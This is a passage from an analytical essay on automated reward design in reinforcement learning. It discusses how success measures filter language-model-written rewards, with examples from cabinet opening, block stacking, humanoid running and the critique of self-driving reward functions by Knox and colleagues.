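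The kettle task shows how this can help. F tests only whether the kettle's spout is close to the bucket, but the description specifies pouring, so the language model will tend to write rewards for pouring. Suppose that 30 of 100 candidates produce policies that pour, five produce policies that hold the spout beside the bucket without pouring, and the other 65 produce policies that do neither. If F passes only the first two groups, and the search picks at random from those that pass, it has an 86% chance (30/35) of picking a policy that pours. F then filters out policies that clearly fail, and the description accounts for much of what is good about the rest.

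The robot dog experiment is evidence of the same effect. Safety instructions in the description produced a policy that walked on the real robot, even though F measured only speed in simulation.

However, F would have ranked that policy below one that could not walk at all. Background knowledge determines which candidates exist, but selection can then favour the ones that give up whatever F omits. How much this matters depends on whether the omitted quality conflicts with F. Suppose speed and steadiness both vary among candidates in a bell curve, with correlation ρ, and the search selects on speed alone. On average, the winner's steadiness differs from that of a typical candidate by

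ρ × k standard deviations

where k is how far the fastest candidate stands above the average in speed. For 16 candidates k is about 1.8, and for 400 it is about 3.0. If speed and steadiness are unrelated (ρ = 0), the winner is as steady as a typical candidate, and all the benefit of the description survives. If faster policies tend to be less steady (ρ = −0.5), the winner of 16 is about 0.9 standard deviations less steady than average, and the winner of 400 about 1.5. A larger search therefore loses more of what the description contributed, but only where that quality gets in the way of a high F.

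A yes-or-no F does less damage of this kind than a measure with no upper limit, because it scores all candidates that succeed in every attempt equally. A speed measure always gives the faster policy a higher score, however fast the others already are.

### Does a search need a measure at all?

Without a comparison of the policies, the search has no basis for keeping one reward over another. Systems that replace the hand-written formula with human viewers, a vision-language model or generated metrics still make that comparison.

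Mathewson argues that rewards in general come from people, because people decide what counts as good behaviour. Even Go needed such a decision. AlphaGo's reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but players do not always agree on when a game has ended or who has won, so the researchers had to adopt rules that let a program compute the result. These rules give the same result as most others, except in rare cases.

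Mathewson adds that evolving the reward only raises the question of where the evolutionary fitness function comes from. People would still judge whether the resulting behaviour was intelligent or interesting.

But the premise has a broad and a narrow meaning. In the broad sense, a measure is any way of telling which policy is better, and every search needs one. In the narrow sense, a measure is a formula that somebody writes, and some searches do without one. The chicken-and-egg argument depends on the narrow sense, because the difficulty it describes is in writing a measure. Judging which policy is better can be much easier than writing a formula. Knox and colleagues observe that people find it hard to give drives consistent numerical scores, but sometimes find it easy to say which of two drives is better.

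Judging finished policies also lets people account for things they had not thought of in advance. Mathewson describes how Sony's researchers first rewarded their racing agent for its progress around the track. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking. The Gran Turismo researchers argue that users often refine their idea of the best behaviour only after seeing what an agent does. A person who compares policies in every round can act on such discoveries, which a formula fixed before the search cannot include.

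Human judgement takes more work as the number of policies grows, and the Gran Turismo researchers note that relying on it can largely defeat the purpose of an automated search. Using a model as the judge avoids that work but makes the comparisons less reliable.

### Four tasks

The argument is more convincing for some tasks than for others. In each task below, the specification may be removed, reduced or relocated. It is *removed* if the system makes a decision well enough that people no longer have to. It is *reduced* if people still have a decision to make, but a smaller or easier one. It is *relocated* if people face the same decision in F that they used to face in the reward.

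| Task | What F tests | What the search works out | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a cabinet door | Whether the joint has passed 0.39 | How to reward reaching, gripping and pulling | How far open is open enough |
| Stacking two blocks | Two distances and a height | How to reward picking up and placing each block | What counts as a finished stack |
| Running humanoid | Distance gained | How to reward balance and leg movement | How the robot should look when it runs |
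| Driving | Speed, position and collisions | How to reward good driving at each moment | How to weigh safety, progress, comfort and the law |

#### The cabinet door

To write F for the cabinet, the designer chooses one number and leaves the rest to the search. The designer no longer has to decide how the hand should approach and grip the handle, since any method is fine as long as the door opens. Someone writing the reward by hand would also have to decide what counts as open. So the designer has much less to specify, and F is easier to write than the reward in this case.

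This holds only because the door is simulated. On a real cabinet, the designer would also care about damage to the hinge and handle, and would need to add a force limit to F or rely on the task description to discourage rough handling.

#### Stacking blocks

The success measure F for stacking has three conditions, all on positions. Two distances to the goals must be below 0.07, and a vertical distance must be below 0.03. A person writing the reward would also have to decide how to get each hand to its block, reward a firm grip, and stop the second block from knocking over the first. The search spares them those decisions too.

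But judging by its variable names, the formula does not check whether the hands have let go. A policy that holds the top block in place would pass, even if the tower would fall once the hands released it. Most people would say a stack has to stand by itself, and somebody has to add that requirement to F.

The missing condition is easier to add to F than to a reward. F could require that, for the last 50 steps of an attempt, both hands stay at least 10 cm from the blocks and neither block moves. The same rule used as a reward would give no credit until the robot had stacked the blocks and moved away, so the designer would need more terms to guide it there, including one that encourages it to let go at the right moment. The designer still has less to specify with F than with a reward, though the reduction is smaller than for the cabinet because the designer has to think about what a finished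 stack is.

#### The running humanoid

If the designer wants only speed, the success measure F is as simple for the humanoid as for the cabinet. F is hard to write for the humanoid because most viewers preferred a slower, steadier robot whose reward design a person had guided with written comments.

Some of what they wanted is easy to add to F, such as a rule against falling and a limit on how far the body may lean. The hand-written reward would have needed the same rules, so this part of the specification has only been moved into F. A natural-looking run is harder to define. No short formula captures it, and a designer would have as much difficulty writing one for F as for the reward.

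The person who steered the preferred robot did not have to write such a formula, because the language model turned their comments into reward terms and weights. Commenting is still specification, but it is a smaller job and requires no knowledge of reinforcement learning. For the humanoid, automated reward design reduces the work of specifying speed and moves the work of specifying style, either into a formula that is hard to write or into the comments of someone who has to watch every round.

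#### Driving

Driving is the strongest example for the chicken-and-egg argument. Knox and colleagues list what a measure of good driving might have to include: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians may weigh these differently, and the right balance may vary by region.

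They tried to write down three of these components and found problems with each.

- **Progress.** An obvious choice is the share of the route completed. But a car that always stops halfway then gets the same average score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off. Most passengers would prefer the second service.
- **The law.** Penalties come as fines, lost time and possibly imprisonment, which have no common unit.
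- **Passenger experience.** Late braking can frighten a passenger even if the car was never in danger, and asking for a rating after every trip would be a nuisance and give biased answers.

Existing performance figures do not solve the problem. California requires self-driving car companies to report how far their cars drive, on average, before the automatic system hands over control or a safety driver takes it. That figure covers only distance and one kind of bad event. It also depends on how cautious the safety drivers are, since a driver who takes over early may prevent a collision but makes the figure worse.

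People can make these choices badly even in published work. Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for two imaginary cases under nine of the published reward functions. In one case the car crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Seven of the nine functions gave a higher total to crashing than to staying parked.

They then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function scored it lower than a parked car. For example, suppose a reward function gives 10 for completing a 10 km trip, −5 for crashing halfway, and 0 for staying parked. A car that completes one trip for every two that end in a crash scores 10 − 2 × 5 = 0, the same as a parked car. It has driven 20 km and crashed twice, so the break-even rate is one crash every 10 km. To lower that rate to one crash every million kilometres, the penalty would have to be about 1,000,000,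 or 100,000 times the reward for a completed trip.

None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, according to Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real road safety is not the right standard.)

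Keeping F separate from the reward would help with part of this problem. One possible reason for a small penalty is that a large one can teach a half-trained car that never moving is safest. F doesn't have to help the car learn, so it can include the full penalty while the reward uses a smaller one. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement within the reward, where the penalty starts small and rises to its true value as the car improves.

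But someone still has to choose the true value, and a written F can misrepresent it as badly as a reward can. Hazra and colleagues' driving measure seems to fail the parked-car test. A parked car has a speed score of 0, so it can average at most 0.5 even if it is exactly on its path, while a car that drives perfectly for 500 steps and then crashes scores about 0.996 if the measure averages over the steps driven. Anyone who writes a driving measure can run this kind of test before starting a search, since it takes only two imaginary drives and no training.

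Knox and colleagues suggest choosing the weights by expressing every component in money. Governments already do this for some components. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million when weighing small changes in risk. Using money would give the components a common unit, but people would still have to agree on a price for each. Almost all of the specification has moved into the success measure, and the search removes only the less contentious part, which is deciding how to reward the car from moment to moment.

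Hazra and colleagues' answer is to compare videos, which works for some of these qualities. Viewers can see whether a car steers smoothly or keeps to its lane, but not how often it crashes if crashes are rare. A clip of 35 seconds at 10 metres per second covers 350 metres, so a car that crashes once in a million kilometres would crash in about one clip in three million. To choose between two cars that are both fairly safe, somebody has to measure their crash rates over long distances and decide how much a lower rate is worth.
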